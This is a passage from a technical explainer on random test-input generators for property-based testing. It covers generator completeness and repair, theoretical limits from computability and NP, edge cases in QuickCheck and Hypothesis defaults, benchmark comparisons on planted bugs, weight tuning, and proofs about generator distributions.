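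The proof covers which values the generator can produce, but not how likely each one is. Ng and colleagues give the example of a Palamedes generator for natural numbers that returns 0 half the time. If each further step also stops with probability one half, a number above 30 appears about once in two billion draws. Tests using this generator would almost never find a bug that only the number 31 triggers, even though the generator is complete.

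### Repairing an incomplete generator

Many projects already have a hand-written generator that may have gaps. Zhou and colleagues designed a type system that can detect them. An ordinary type limits what an expression may return. If a generator has the type "even integer", it never returns an odd number, but it could return 2 every time. A *coverage type* instead lists values that the generator must be able to return. (This has nothing to do with code coverage.)

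Suppose a generator draws an integer *n*, returns it if *n* is even and fails otherwise. To show that the generator covers the even numbers, the type checker has to prove that for every even number *v*, some draw *n* makes the generator return *v*. Here *n* = *v* works. For the search-tree generator that can't stop early, the corresponding claim is false, because no sequence of draws between −20 and 20 produces a tree with one key.

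LaFontaine and colleagues' tool Cobb adds the missing cases to a generator. For example, a generator might produce only lists of exactly *n* + 1 even numbers when the programmer wanted every non-empty list of up to *n* + 1. Cobb first compares the lists the generator can produce with those the programmer wanted and identifies what the generator lacks, in this case the ability to stop after one element when *n* isn't zero. It marks the places in the code where a patch could go. Then it builds small expressions from the available parts, computes what each would add, and drops those that add nothing new. If several expressions each cover part of the gap, Cobb joins them with a random choice. In this example, one expression that produces a list with a single random even number is enough.

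To test Cobb, LaFontaine and colleagues deleted branches from complete generators for lists and trees. Cobb repaired every generator, usually with code equivalent to what they had deleted. Repairs took less than 9 seconds for sorted lists, 61 to 101 seconds for red-black trees and 42 to 215 seconds for search trees. Repairing one generator of small typed programs took almost 45 minutes. A project only has to repair a generator once, because the repaired generator runs like any other.

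They also tried two simpler ways to fill the gaps. One inserted a default generator, which restores completeness but brings back invalid inputs. The other required only that the code return valid values, and preferred the shortest code. In six of nine versions of a list generator, it inserted an empty list, which was the right repair in only three of those six.

Goldstein and colleagues compared Palamedes with Cobb on their own 32 preconditions. Cobb solved 13 when they gave it only the generator's control flow and 15 when they removed a single element. Another 20 hours of work added three more. The comparison probably understates what Cobb can do. Cobb reported that 9 of the remaining cases, all very simple, needed no repair, and Goldstein and colleagues suspect a fault in their setup or in Cobb's implementation.

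### Sets that no generator can cover

All these tools fail on some preconditions, and Yu and colleagues prove that no better tool could handle every one. They model a generator as a program that reads random bits and, with probability 1, eventually writes an output. They consider only its support, the set of outputs it can produce, so their negative results hold whatever probabilities it assigns to those outputs.

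If time doesn't matter, the sets that a generator can cover are exactly the *recursively enumerable* ones. A set is recursively enumerable if some program can confirm every member in a finite time, though it may run forever on anything else. The proof works in both directions:

- Given a generator, a program can confirm that *x* is a member by trying every finite string of random bits until one makes the generator output *x*.
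- Given a program that confirms members, one can build a generator for any set that isn't empty. It first finds one member *x*<sub>0</sub> by running the confirming program on many strings in turn, a few steps at a time. It then draws a random string and a random time limit. If the program confirms the string within the limit, the generator outputs the string, and otherwise it outputs *x*<sub>0</sub>.

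This result implies that a complete generator exists in principle for C programs that take no input, finish, and have no undefined behaviour, because running such a program can confirm that it had none. Rejection sampling can't provide this generator.

Yu and colleagues' contrasting example is a termination checker, a tool that should warn about every program that may run forever. Testing it requires programs and inputs that do run forever, such as a loop whose counter starts at 0, increases by 4 each time and must equal 19 for the loop to stop. A generator can produce many of these, but not all of them. Running a program confirms that it stops, if it does. If another program could confirm every case that never stops, running the two side by side would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible for programs with unlimited memory. Every generator for this test therefore misses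 some non-terminating programs, and the checker may be wrong about them.

### Planting a witness

A useful generator must also be fast. Yu and colleagues call a generator efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of its output. Every set that such a generator can cover is in *NP*, the class of sets whose members each have a short certificate that a program can check quickly. The generator's random bits serve as the certificate, since rerunning the generator on them shows whether it outputs the claimed member.

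Membership in some of these sets is very hard to decide. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and reports whether any assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. No known method solves this quickly for all formulas, but a generator can produce satisfiable ones easily by choosing the answer first:

1. Choose a random assignment, such as *a* true, *b* false and *c* true.
2. Build each clause, a list of conditions joined by "or", around one condition that this assignment satisfies, such as "not *b*". Choose the rest of the clause at random.
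3. Join the clauses with "and".

Every clause is true under the chosen assignment, so the formula is satisfiable. The generator is also complete, because it can produce any satisfiable formula in this form by first choosing an assignment that satisfies it. If the solver reports one of these formulas as unsatisfiable, it has a bug, and the tester knows this without solving the formula.

Computer scientists call this *planting a witness*. For example, to generate graphs that have a path visiting every vertex exactly once, a generator can put the vertices in a random order, connect them in that order and then add random edges. Yu and colleagues prove that every efficient generator is a form of witness planting, although sometimes the witness is only the string of random bits.

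Exposing the opposite bug, where a solver calls an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, requires unsatisfiable formulas, which have no obvious witness for a generator to plant. Unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt, no efficient generator can cover all of these formulas. If the solver must also output the assignment it found, the tester can often use that as the oracle instead, substituting the assignment into whatever formula the generator produced to check the answer.

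A precondition may have no efficient generator even if it is quick to check. A hash function turns long strings into shorter ones, so some pairs of different strings must share a hash. Checking a pair takes only two hash computations, but if the function is collision-resistant, no efficient generator can produce such pairs. Modern cryptography assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist.

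A precondition that random inputs rarely satisfy can still be easy for a generator to meet. A random file matches its own 32-bit checksum about once in four billion tries, but a generator can write the contents first and then compute the checksum.

### Why "and" is hard to automate

Ideally, a testing library would let programmers combine generators the way they combine conditions, with "or", "and" and "not". "Or" is easy, because the library can choose one of two generators at random. Yu and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, no library can provide an efficient general "and" or "not". An efficient "not" would turn the generator of satisfiable formulas into one for unsatisfiable formulas.

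An efficient way to combine generators with "and" would give an efficient generator for every set in NP, including the colliding pairs. To see this, let *L* be any set in NP, and let *L*′ be the same strings with 00 put in front of each. Let *A* be all strings that start with 01, and *B* all strings that start with 10. The set of strings in *L*′ or *A* has an efficient generator, which guesses a string and a certificate, outputs the string if the certificate is valid, and otherwise outputs a fixed string from *A*. The same works for *L*′ or *B*. Since *A* and *B* share no strings, any string in both combined sets must be in *L*′, so combining the two generators with "and" would generate *L*′, and removing the 00 from each output would give *L*.

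Palamedes does handle many conditions joined by "and", because it uses the conditions' definitions and not just a generator for each. Suppose a list must have length *k* and contain only 2s. A library that has only the two generators might draw lists of 2s until one has the right length. Palamedes combines the two definitions into a single pass and writes *k* 2s directly. This is consistent with the theorem, because Palamedes isn't guaranteed to find a generator for every predicate.

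A library could also restrict which conditions programmers may write. Yu and colleagues identify a class of conditions that can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" while preserving efficient generation. These are the conditions a program can check with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. The class includes whether a graph has a path between two points and, they say, most checks of whether an input is syntactically well formed. It corresponds to a restricted version of the query language Datalog, so in theory a compiler could turn such conditions into generators.

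### What the limits leave open

These impossibility results concern generators that cover an entire set at every size, which testers often don't need. Csmith, for example, has found compiler bugs without covering all of C. Testers may also be able to find a bug that appears on small inputs even if generation becomes infeasible for large ones, because the theorems describe how running time grows with input size and set no minimum for small inputs.

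Rejection sampling also remains practical when valid inputs become rare only slowly as inputs grow. About one in 69 numbers near 2<sup>100</sup> is prime, so a generator of large primes can draw numbers and test them. The average number of draws grows in proportion to the number of digits, whereas for sorted lists it grows factorially with length.

A generator can also call a SAT solver while it builds inputs. With a perfect solver, it can cover any set in NP in a polynomial number of steps. Real solvers are fast on many formulas and slow on others, so how well this works depends on the precondition.

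The positive results also ignore probabilities, so they need similar caution. The general construction for recursively enumerable sets is complete, but it outputs *x*<sub>0</sub> whenever a random string does not pass the check in time. If valid strings are rare, nearly every test will use *x*<sub>0</sub>, and a bug that only other inputs trigger will have a tiny *p*.

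## Edge cases, input size and dependence between inputs

A sound and complete generator can still omit important inputs from almost every run. Programmers often call such inputs edge cases, usually meaning extreme values such as the empty list or the largest integer. In randomized testing, it is more useful to define an *edge case* by its probability, as a class of inputs that matters to the program but that the generator almost never draws. By this definition, an input can be an edge case for one generator but not for another.

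### Three edge cases in numbers

Signed 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest one has no positive counterpart, so Java's `Math.abs` returns it unchanged, still negative. If a generator draws uniformly from all 2<sup>32</sup> values, each test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering a bug that depends on this. A run of 100 tests has about one chance in 43 million of finding the bug, and a tester would need about three billion tests for an even chance. Zero is an ordinary input, but this generator produces it just as rarely.

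Other bugs appear only when two inputs match. Suppose a test takes two keys, and the program fails only if they are equal. If the generator draws both uniformly and independently from *m* values, the second key matches the first with probability 1/*m*. With keys from −20 to 20, the probability is 1 in 41, and 100 tests have a 92% chance of finding the bug. With 32-bit keys, the probability is 1 in 2³², the same as that of drawing the lowest integer.

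Size limits can rule out an input completely. QuickCheck gives each generator a number called the *size*, which rises from 0 to 99 over a default run of 100 tests. Its list generator draws each length uniformly between 0 and the current size. Suppose a program copies a list into a 128-element buffer without checking the length. It fails only on lists of at least 129 elements, so *p* is 0 in every test. Lists near the maximum size are rare too. A default run contains about 16 lists of 50 or more elements on average, but 56% of runs contain none with 90 or more. Running more tests won't expose the buffer bug, because the default maximum size in QuickCheck's 2018 source is 100 regardless of the number of tests. Since 2024, testers have been able to raise the maximum for a single property with `withMaxSize`.

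### Narrow and wide ranges

Changing a generator's range often makes one kind of bug easier to find and another harder. The table compares the equal-keys bug with the bug in the version of `insert` that stores each key in a signed byte and so fails on keys outside −128 to 127.

| Range of keys | Two keys are equal | One key is outside −128 to 127 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 to 20 | 1 in 41 | never |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 1 in 2,001 | 87% |
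| all 32-bit integers | 1 in 4.3 billion | over 99.9999% |

A generator can also mix a narrow range with a wide one. If it chooses at random between the ranges in the first and last rows for each key, both keys come from the narrow range a quarter of the time, so they are equal in about 0.6% of tests. If it chooses once per test and uses the same range for both keys, they are equal twice as often, in 1.2% of tests. This raises the chance that 100 tests find the equal-keys bug from 46% to 71%. With either method, half of all keys come from the wide range, which is plenty to find the signed-byte bug.

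### What QuickCheck and Hypothesis draw by default

QuickCheck draws an `Int`, Haskell's ordinary integer type, uniformly between minus the size and plus the size, so a default run never tries an integer above 99. *Property testing in depth* (2020), a post on the software blog CS SYD, demonstrates this with the false property that every `Int` is below 100, which passes all 100 tests. It argues that large values could make tests very slow, because programs often use an `Int` as the length of a list, but that leaving them out lets real bugs through.

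QuickCheck uses a different rule for `Int64` than for `Int`, although the two types hold the same values on a 64-bit machine. The `Int64` range roughly doubles with each step or two in size and covers the whole type by size 79. This makes the signed-byte bug easy to find, but two `Int64` keys are equal only about once per default run on average, nearly always in the first six tests. Lists have at most five elements at those sizes, so a bug that needs both equal keys and a long list is very hard to find. Two `Int` keys are equal about three times per run, always including the first test, when the size is 0 and both keys are 0.

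According to its changelog, QuickCheck has generated small values for `Int` since a 2014 release. That release also added a modifier called `Large`, which draws from the entire range.

For `Double`, the usual floating-point type, QuickCheck chooses evenly among five sources: numbers between 0 and 1, whole numbers, fractions with small denominators, and two kinds of fraction between minus the size and plus the size. None of them produces infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). QuickCheck has code for shrinking NaN, but a tester has to supply a generator that produces it. The false property that *x* + 1 always differs from *x* passes every default run because the inputs never reach about nine quadrillion, where `Double` can no longer represent every whole number and the property first fails.

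Text in QuickCheck is a list of characters, so the same length limit applies. QuickCheck draws each character from the 128 ASCII characters three times in four, and otherwise from the whole of Unicode. This makes accents and emoji likely, but only about 6% of ten-character strings are pure ASCII. If a program immediately rejects non-ASCII characters, few tests with longer strings pass that check.

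According to Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference*, `integers()` and `floats()` have no default bounds, and `floats()` can return infinities and NaN unless the tester excludes them. By default, `text()` can use any Unicode character except surrogates, which are codes reserved for use in pairs to encode other characters.

Claessen and Hughes left the distribution to the tester, whereas Hypothesis's developers say in *Domain and distribution* that the user should choose which inputs are possible and the library should choose how likely each one is. They argue that people tune a distribution too closely to the bugs they already suspect, and that a distribution that suits one property may not suit another. They recommend allowing the widest possible set of inputs and limiting it only after substantial slowdowns. Hypothesis's current distribution favours the endpoints of a range and mixes integers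 of different bit-widths. The developers call it "actually really complicated", and this complexity makes it hard for a tester to calculate *p* in advance.

### Boundary values and repeated values

Suppose an integer generator takes 10% of its draws from five boundary values (the lowest integer, −1, 0, 1 and the highest) and draws the rest uniformly from all 32-bit integers. Each boundary value appears in 2% of tests, so 100 tests have an 87% chance of finding the `Math.abs` bug. Every other value is only a tenth less likely than under purely uniform draws. An OCaml generator in Jane Street's *Module Core_kernel__.Quickcheck.Make_int* uses boundary values in this way and can still produce every value in the range.

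Boundary bias works less well when several inputs must be extreme together. Two independent keys are both the highest integer in only 0.04% of tests, so 100 tests find a bug that requires both about 4% of the time. Boundary bias also misses boundaries that exist only inside the program. The Argon2 bug began just above 512, which was neither the end of an integer type nor the end of the tested range. Hypothesis collects constants from imported source files to find boundaries like this, but this one was in C code beneath the Python bindings.

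A generator can trigger bugs that need equal inputs by copying an earlier value. If it reuses the first key as the second 10% of the time, the two keys are equal in at least 10% of tests, however wide the range. Hypothesis does something similar when it copies one part of an earlier test case over another part and runs the result. According to its changelog, a December 2019 release made this work better for complex values.

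Copying makes inputs with no repeats rarer. In a list of ten keys where each key after the first has a 10% chance of being a copy of an earlier key, only 39% of lists contain no copies. Copying also doesn't make other relationships more common, such as two keys that differ by exactly 1.

### Trying every small input

A tool can also enumerate inputs in a fixed order, starting with the smallest, as the 2008 Haskell library SmallCheck does. If it finishes all inputs up to some limit, it has found every bug they can trigger, so testers don't need to estimate the probability that it missed one among them. Testers who use it assume that most bugs can be triggered by a small input.

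The number of inputs grows very fast, though. There are 9,431 binary trees with up to four nodes and keys from 1 to 5, but 35.7 million with up to seven nodes. Only 188 of the 35.7 million meet the precondition for search trees, and none of those has seven nodes, because that would require seven different keys and only five are available. Enumeration also can't realistically reach the list of 129 elements that overflows the buffer.

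### Switching features off

*Swarm testing* switches off some of the generator's features at random before each test. This helps when one feature undoes the effect of another. Suppose a test runs 20 random operations on a stack, each equally likely to add or remove an item, and the program fails only when the stack holds 20 items. The test triggers the failure only if all 20 operations are additions, which happens about once in a million tests.

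Now suppose the generator first picks one of three settings with equal probability: additions only, removals only, or both. A third of all tests contain only additions, so the bug appears almost immediately. But only a third of the tests can find bugs that require both operations, and this share can shrink as features are added. If each feature is independently on half the time, a bug that needs five particular features can appear in only 1 test in 32.

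Hypothesis uses swarm testing for tests that run sequences of operations. Choosing one range per test, as in the earlier example, applies much the same idea to integers. An early version of Hypothesis split a single size setting among the elements of a list, so long lists tended to contain small values. In a related change, MacIver (2015) replaced this setting with randomly drawn parameters, partly so that a long list could have either a low or a high average.

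### Comparing generators on planted bugs

Calculating *p* requires knowing which inputs make the program fail. Keles and colleagues avoid this problem in Etna by planting bugs and measuring how quickly each generator finds them. An Etna *task* consists of a mutant (a program with a planted bug) and a property that the bug breaks. By default, Etna runs each generator on each task ten times, for up to 60 seconds each time. A generator solves the task only if it finds the bug in all ten runs.

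*Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (2026) lists 167 tasks in the Haskell comparison, with 53 on search trees, 58 on red-black trees, 20 on the simply typed lambda calculus and 36 on System F with subtyping. The last two are small programming languages from type theory. Keles and colleagues compared a hand-written QuickCheck generator that builds only valid inputs with three simpler methods, one random and two enumerators (SmallCheck and LeanCheck). The simpler methods follow the structure of the data type and filter out invalid inputs.

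| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Hand-written, random (QuickCheck) | 100% |
| Enumerative (LeanCheck) | 82% |
| Type-driven, random (QuickCheck) | 74% |
| Enumerative (SmallCheck) | 35% |

The hand-written generator was also significantly faster on 83 of the 124 tasks that both random generators solved, and it needed significantly fewer valid inputs on 89 of them.

The difference between SmallCheck and LeanCheck shows how much the order of enumerated inputs matters. Among the first thousand trees each tool generates, only 1% of SmallCheck's are valid search trees, compared with 13% of LeanCheck's. Some of SmallCheck's trees have ten nodes, while LeanCheck's have at most four. LeanCheck also ran more than a hundred times as many tests per second. On one search-tree task, it found the bug in about a hundredth of a second, while SmallCheck took 26 seconds.

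LeanCheck's lead over type-driven QuickCheck is harder to interpret. LeanCheck solved 13 tasks that QuickCheck didn't, but QuickCheck found the bug in at least one trial on 10 of those. Etna counts a task as solved only if the bug is found in all ten trials. This is strict towards random methods, since a generator that finds a bug in 90% of trials has only a 35% chance of finding it in all ten. Still, a programmer who runs a test once would also notice the difference, because QuickCheck sometimes needed less than a second and sometimes ran out of time on the same task, while LeanCheck tries the same inputs in every trial. According to its documentation, LeanCheck uses a lot of memory, and Keles and colleagues ran it on a server with plenty of memory.

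How well enumeration works can also depend on details that hardly matter to a random generator. Many of the tree properties take both trees and keys, and Keles and colleagues had always listed the trees first. When they put the trees last, SmallCheck solved 17 more tasks, some in a few milliseconds, and LeanCheck solved one more. For the two languages, reversing the order in which the enumerators tried kinds of expression made much less difference.

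### Generators in other languages

Keles and colleagues ran a second comparison in Rocq, which included the generators that QuickChick derives from rules and a coverage-guided fuzzer that mutates type-driven inputs. All the methods solved most of the search-tree tasks within 0.1 seconds. Discarding inputs therefore adds little time when the tests are fast and small trees can expose the bugs. The methods differed more on red-black trees. The hand-written generator solved every task in under ten seconds, while the derived generator failed on 10 tasks, the type-driven generator on 23 and the fuzzer on 25.

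Another set of tasks involved a simulated machine that must keep secret data from affecting public results. The property takes two machine states that agree on all public data, runs both and checks that the public results still agree. Two independently generated states almost never agree on all public data, so the type-driven generator was nearly useless. One version of the fuzzer generates one state and copies it to make the pair. Keles and colleagues report that fuzzers solved roughly 30 of these tasks at least once in ten trials, but solved fewer than 10 of them all ten times. The hand-written generator was clearly the best.

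They also wrote the same kind of hand-written generator in Haskell, Rocq, OCaml, Racket and Rust. All five found essentially every bug quickly. For search trees, even the slowest found all 52 bugs with 130 milliseconds of generation time. In these experiments, language mattered much less than whether the generator produced suitable inputs. The programs are small and have hand-planted bugs, so the percentages may not carry over to larger software.

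### When larger inputs are worse

Many testers believe that larger inputs find more bugs, because a large input contains many small ones and exercises more behaviour at once. This is often true when the bug depends on a relationship within one input, such as a repeated key. In a list of five integer keys drawn from −20 to 20, the chance that some key appears twice is 22%. With ten keys it is 70%, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of keys.

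Keles and colleagues tested how the size of a search tree affects bug finding, using trees with 3 to 30 nodes. For a tree of *n* nodes, their generator drew keys from 1 to 2*n*. They measured the average number of inputs needed to find each bug over 100 trials. Small trees were generally sufficient, and on some tasks large trees did much worse.

One such task needs two key-value pairs with equal keys and different values. If the generator also draws keys uniformly from 1 to 2*n*, two keys match with probability 1/(2*n*), which is 17% for 3 nodes but only 1.7% for 30.

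The chance of detection fell most steeply for a faulty `delete` that removes a key only if it is at the root. The property deletes two keys in both orders and compares the results. This exposes the bug only if one key is the root and the other becomes the root once the first is deleted. With uniformly random keys, each condition has probability 1/(2*n*), and either key can meet either condition, so the chance of both is 1/(2*n*<sup>2</sup>). It falls from about 5.6% for 3 nodes to 0.06% for 30, a factor of 100.

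Tree size made little difference to a third task, although this task also depends on a shared key. Its faulty union of two trees sometimes keeps the wrong value when both contain the same key. Each tree holds half the keys in the range, so a random key is in both trees about a quarter of the time, whatever their size.

This experiment changed the range of keys along with the size of the tree, and the calculations suggest that the range caused much of the decline. If the keys had always come from 1 to 60, any given pair would have matched with probability 1 in 60, even in the smallest trees. A tree of 3 different keys can use a range of 3, but a tree of 30 needs a range of at least 30. Small trees have an advantage because they allow a narrow range, so a generator loses that advantage if it doesn't narrow the range for them.

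The same issue affected the tools themselves. Rocq's fuzzer originally moved to very large inputs early in a run. It found more bugs after Keles and colleagues made the size grow more gradually and fixed a bug that had filled its store of saved inputs with uninteresting ones. In OCaml, the QCheck library's default settings produced many trees with one or two nodes, and most of the others had several thousand. Its integers also came from too wide a range to collide. Crowbar's list generator made lists that were too short, because it stops with probability one half before each element, so at most 1 list in 64 has more than five elements. Keles and colleagues adjusted both libraries' generation before comparing them, so their results don't show how well the default settings would have done.

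They recommend properties with fewer inputs where possible, and otherwise a generator that chooses the inputs together. They see their results as some support for Hedgehog, a Haskell library that makes users build generators by hand instead of choosing one automatically for each type. For `prop_insert_valid`, a generator that chooses the key and tree together could take the new key from the tree in half of all tests. The duplicate-key bug would then have a *p* of at least 50% for any nonempty tree, regardless of the tree's size or the range of keys.

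## Measuring, tuning and proving a generator's distribution

Taking half of all new keys from the tree makes duplicate keys common, but a programmer would only do this after noticing that the generator rarely produces them. That can be hard to see from the code. Here is a Python version of the skewed generator that Palamedes produces for natural numbers:

```python
def gen_nat():
    if random() < 0.5:
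        return 0
    return 1 + gen_nat()
```

It is sound and complete, since it returns only natural numbers and can return any of them. To return *n*, it has to continue *n* times and then stop, so

P(*n*) = (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup> × 1/2 = 1/2<sup>*n*+1</sup>.

A number above 30 requires at least 31 continuations in a row, which have probability 1/2<sup>31</sup>, the one in two billion mentioned earlier. Half of the draws return 0 and the other half add 1 to a fresh draw, so the average *m* satisfies *m* = ½(1 + *m*), which gives *m* = 1. A run of 100 tests tries only about seven different numbers.

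### Measuring what a generator produces

In *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) report that developers struggled to produce distributions that they believed tested a property well, and complained that their tools gave them little visible feedback. In *Tyche*, Goldstein, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared popular frameworks in six programming languages. All six let testers print the generated inputs. Four reported how many inputs they had discarded, and four could count inputs by tester-defined labels. Only one warned about a very high discard rate.

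A label is a short description that the test attaches to each input, such as "length 7". The tool prints the percentage of inputs with each label, and some tools also let a tester set a minimum percentage. In metamon, a small property-testing library, `cover` makes a property fail if too few inputs have a given label, even if every individual test passed. QuickCheck's own test suite uses a function of the same name to require that at least 5% of the integers it draws are positive. For `prop_insert_valid`, a tester could require that the tree already contains the new key in at least 10% of tests. The filtered trees from `gen_tree` would fail this check because they contained the key in only about 1% of tests.

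Tyche, built by Goldstein, Tao and colleagues, displays such information as charts inside a code editor. Its first prototype showed how many inputs were distinct, how many were valid and how large they were. The count of distinct inputs would expose a generator that accidentally returns only the empty tree. A tester can add a chart for another feature with one line in the test. In an online study, 40 participants ranked distributions by how well they would find bugs, and did so more accurately with Tyche than with standard tools. The study didn't test whether they would then write better generators. *Ephyra* (2026), a framework designed for use with language models, relies mainly on code coverage for this kind of feedback and has prototype interfaces for adjusting generators in response.

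Measurements from a single run are fairly noisy. If a label applies to 5% of inputs, its share in a run of 100 tests will usually be anywhere from 1% to 9%. More draws fix this for common features, but not for very rare ones. Suppose a tester wants to show that `gen_nat` returns a number above 30 less than once in a billion draws. By the rule of three, they need three billion draws with no such number. The claim is true, but three billion draws would include 1.4 such numbers on average, so the check would fail about three times in four. Ng and colleagues point out that ruling out a rare bad input may require testing the generator for longer than the program.

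Sampling can't establish completeness either, because a value that never appears may be impossible or just rare. And if a generator takes parameters, such as a size limit, a tester can sample it only at particular settings.

### Treating the weights as unknowns

The simplest way to improve `gen_nat` is to change its one weight, which sets the probability *s* of stopping at each step. The generator returns *n* with probability *s*(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *s* = 1/32, the average rises from 1 to 31, and 37% of draws are above 30. The chance of drawing exactly 31 rises from one in 4.3 billion to 1.2%, so 100 tests have a 69% chance of finding a bug that only 31 triggers.

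Most generators have many weights, and their effects interact. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generator that first chooses between two groups of letters, {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*, *e*}, and then chooses a letter from that group. If all choices are even, *c* appears a third of the time and each other letter a sixth of the time, because *c* is in both groups. The programmer can make all five letters equally likely by keeping the choice between groups even and giving *c* half the weight of each other letter. Then *c* has probability 1/5 whichever group is chosen, and each other letter has probability 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5.

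Tjoa and colleagues' system, Loaded Dice, finds such weights automatically. The programmer writes the generator with unknown weights and supplies an *objective*, a formula that scores the resulting distribution. The system then works as follows:

1. It translates the generator into a graph of yes-or-no choices, in which different sequences of choices can share nodes.
2. It works backwards through the graph to express the probability of a result in terms of the weights. If a choice goes one way with probability *w*, and the two branches lead to the result with probabilities *h* and *l*, the total is *wh* + (1 − *w*)*l*.
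3. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score. In this formula, the rate of change with respect to *w* is *h* − *l*, so increasing *w* makes the result more likely if *h* is larger than *l*.
4. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats the calculation.

The objective can be closeness to a target distribution, such as equal numbers of trees of each height. The system measures closeness by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of *t* log(*t*/*p*) over all outcomes, where *t* is an outcome's target probability and *p* is its actual probability. The divergence is 0 if the distributions match and positive otherwise.

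A programmer with no target distribution in mind can tune a generator for variety instead. The usual measure of variety is *entropy*, the sum of −*p* log *p* over all inputs, which is highest when all inputs are equally likely. But when the inputs are trees, maximizing entropy favours large ones, which are rarely valid. Maximizing the share of valid inputs favours trivial ones, so when Tjoa and colleagues tuned a red-black tree generator for validity alone, it produced mostly empty trees.

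They therefore used *specification entropy*, which sums −*p* log *p* over only the valid inputs. If a generator spreads a total probability *v* evenly over *V* valid inputs, its score is *v* ln(*V*/*v*). A generator that draws evenly from ten valid trees, and never produces an invalid one, scores 2.3. One that spreads a tenth of its draws evenly over 10,000 valid trees, with the rest invalid, scores 1.2. A compromise that spreads half its draws evenly over 1,000 valid trees scores 3.8.

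Calculating this score exactly would require listing every possible input, so the system estimates the direction of improvement from samples. It also keeps each weight between 0.1 and 0.9. Without these limits, tuning tended to make the generator avoid varied inputs because they might be invalid.

### Bug finding with tuned weights

Tjoa and colleagues tested their method on Etna's planted bugs in search trees, red-black trees and the simply typed lambda calculus. For each of the three, they tuned a type-driven generator for specification entropy. They also tuned a hand-written generator of well-typed lambda terms, but toward a target number of function applications per term instead: none in 40% of terms, one in 30%, two in 20% and three in 10%. They ran each generator 11 times per bug, with a limit of 60 seconds, and compared the median times.

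| Generator | Speed-up over Etna's generator | Speed-up over the untuned version | Different valid inputs in 100,000 draws, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search trees, type-driven | 3.5× | 5.4× | 2,592 → 14,387 |
| Red-black trees, type-driven | 5.8× | 7.4× | 767 → 2,394 |
| Lambda terms, type-driven | 4.3× | 3.1× | 771 → 11,181 |
| Lambda terms, hand-written | 2.3× | 1.9× | 55,322 → 10,589 |

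Tjoa and colleagues report a speed-up of 3.1 to 7.4 times for the type-driven generators. Both ends of that range come from comparisons with the untuned versions, which give every option equal weight. The speed-up over Etna's existing generators was 3.5 to 5.8 times. Tuning took three to eight minutes, which is long compared with a test that finds a bug in seconds, but a project can reuse the weights in every later run.

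Tuning the weights can't make up for a poorly structured generator. With one fixed weight, `gen_nat` can't produce the numbers from 0 to 100 equally often, since each number is less likely than the one before. It can if the weight depends on the number of steps so far, stopping with probability 1/101 at the first step, 1/100 at the second, and so on. Loaded Dice automatically adds weights like this to generators it derives from data types. For example, the choice at a tree node can depend on the choices above it. Even so, the tuned red-black tree generator produced only 2,394 different valid trees in 100,000 draws. Loaded Dice also requires a maximum input size to be set in advance, which was 4 or 5 levels of recursion in these experiments.

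### A generator with two readings

Tuning a generator changes its distribution but doesn't guarantee anything about it. Basalt, a Lean library by Ng and colleagues, lets programmers prove facts about a generator's distribution. Each generator in Basalt can be read both as a program that draws pseudo-random numbers and returns a test input, and as a mathematical function that assigns a probability to every possible input.

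Basalt makes every random choice with one operation, which picks a whole number between two limits. Interpreted mathematically, a choice from 5 to 10 gives each of the six numbers probability 1/6. When one step depends on another, Basalt multiplies the probabilities along each sequence of choices, then adds the products for sequences that give the same result.

Recursion complicates this, because a generator like `gen_nat` has no fixed limit on its number of steps, and some generators may run forever. Basalt handles both cases with *sub-probability mass functions*, which are like ordinary probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing amount is the probability that the generator never returns.

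One can find these probabilities by allowing one more level of recursion at a time. With no levels, `gen_nat` returns nothing, so every number has probability 0. With one level, the number 0 has probability 1/2. With two, the number 1 also has probability 1/4. After *k* levels, the probabilities add up to 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. Each number's probability never decreases as levels are added, and in the limit the probability of *n* is 1/2<sup>*n*+1</sup>, as derived above. These limits add up to 1, so `gen_nat` finishes with probability 1.

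Claessen and Hughes's early tree generator, which branched twice as often as it stopped, is missing half of its probability. If *t* is the chance of finishing within some number of levels, the chance with one more level is 1/3 + (2/3)*t*<sup>2</sup>, because the generator either stops or branches and has to finish both subtrees. Starting from 0, this gives 0.33, 0.41, 0.44 and so on, approaching 1/2. This limit explains the 50% chance of finishing that they reported.

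Basalt can also prove facts about averages and running time. Ng and colleagues proved that the average of the skewed number generator is at most 1. They also examined a generator of heaps, which are trees whose values never decrease on the way down. At each step, the generator either stops or creates two subtrees, with equal probability, so half of its heaps are empty. But its average running time is infinite, because the average number of calls, *c*, must satisfy *c* = 1 + ½ × 2*c*, which has no finite solution. Sampling would never show this directly, because any finite number of completed runs has a finite average.

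The proofs are about ideal random choices, but the running program uses a pseudo-random number generator written in C. Ng and colleagues compared this C code with a Lean version on 1,000 seeds, checking 100 values per seed. They assumed that the C code's numbers behave like independent uniform draws and proved, for each generator, that the program would follow the mathematical reading under that assumption.

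### Cedar

Cedar is a language for writing authorization policies, which determine who may do what in an application. Its developers maintain a production version in Rust and a formally verified model in Lean, and run both on generated policies to look for differences. According to Ng and colleagues, the developers needed about six months to produce a first working generator of about 5,400 lines of code. They then changed it in 39 of the 41 months after its release.

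Ng and colleagues wanted to see whether Specimen could replace this work. Specimen requires rules, but Cedar defined a valid policy with an ordinary function, so they used Claude Opus 5.0 to translate the function into 159 inductive relations and to prove that these matched it. Specimen then derived the generators in about a minute, along with proofs of soundness and completeness. The derived code, including supporting functions, is about 54,500 lines long, but the developers wouldn't have to maintain it by hand.

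The Cedar developers had repeatedly adjusted their own generator to control the size of its output, and Ng and colleagues identified three recurring problems in those changes. A language model wrote the proofs that the new generators meet bounds related to each:

- A schema lists the types of users, actions and resources in an application, and each permitted combination is a *request environment*. The number of request environments never exceeds a limit that the tester sets. If that limit is at least two, a schema has more than one request environment with probability at least 27%.
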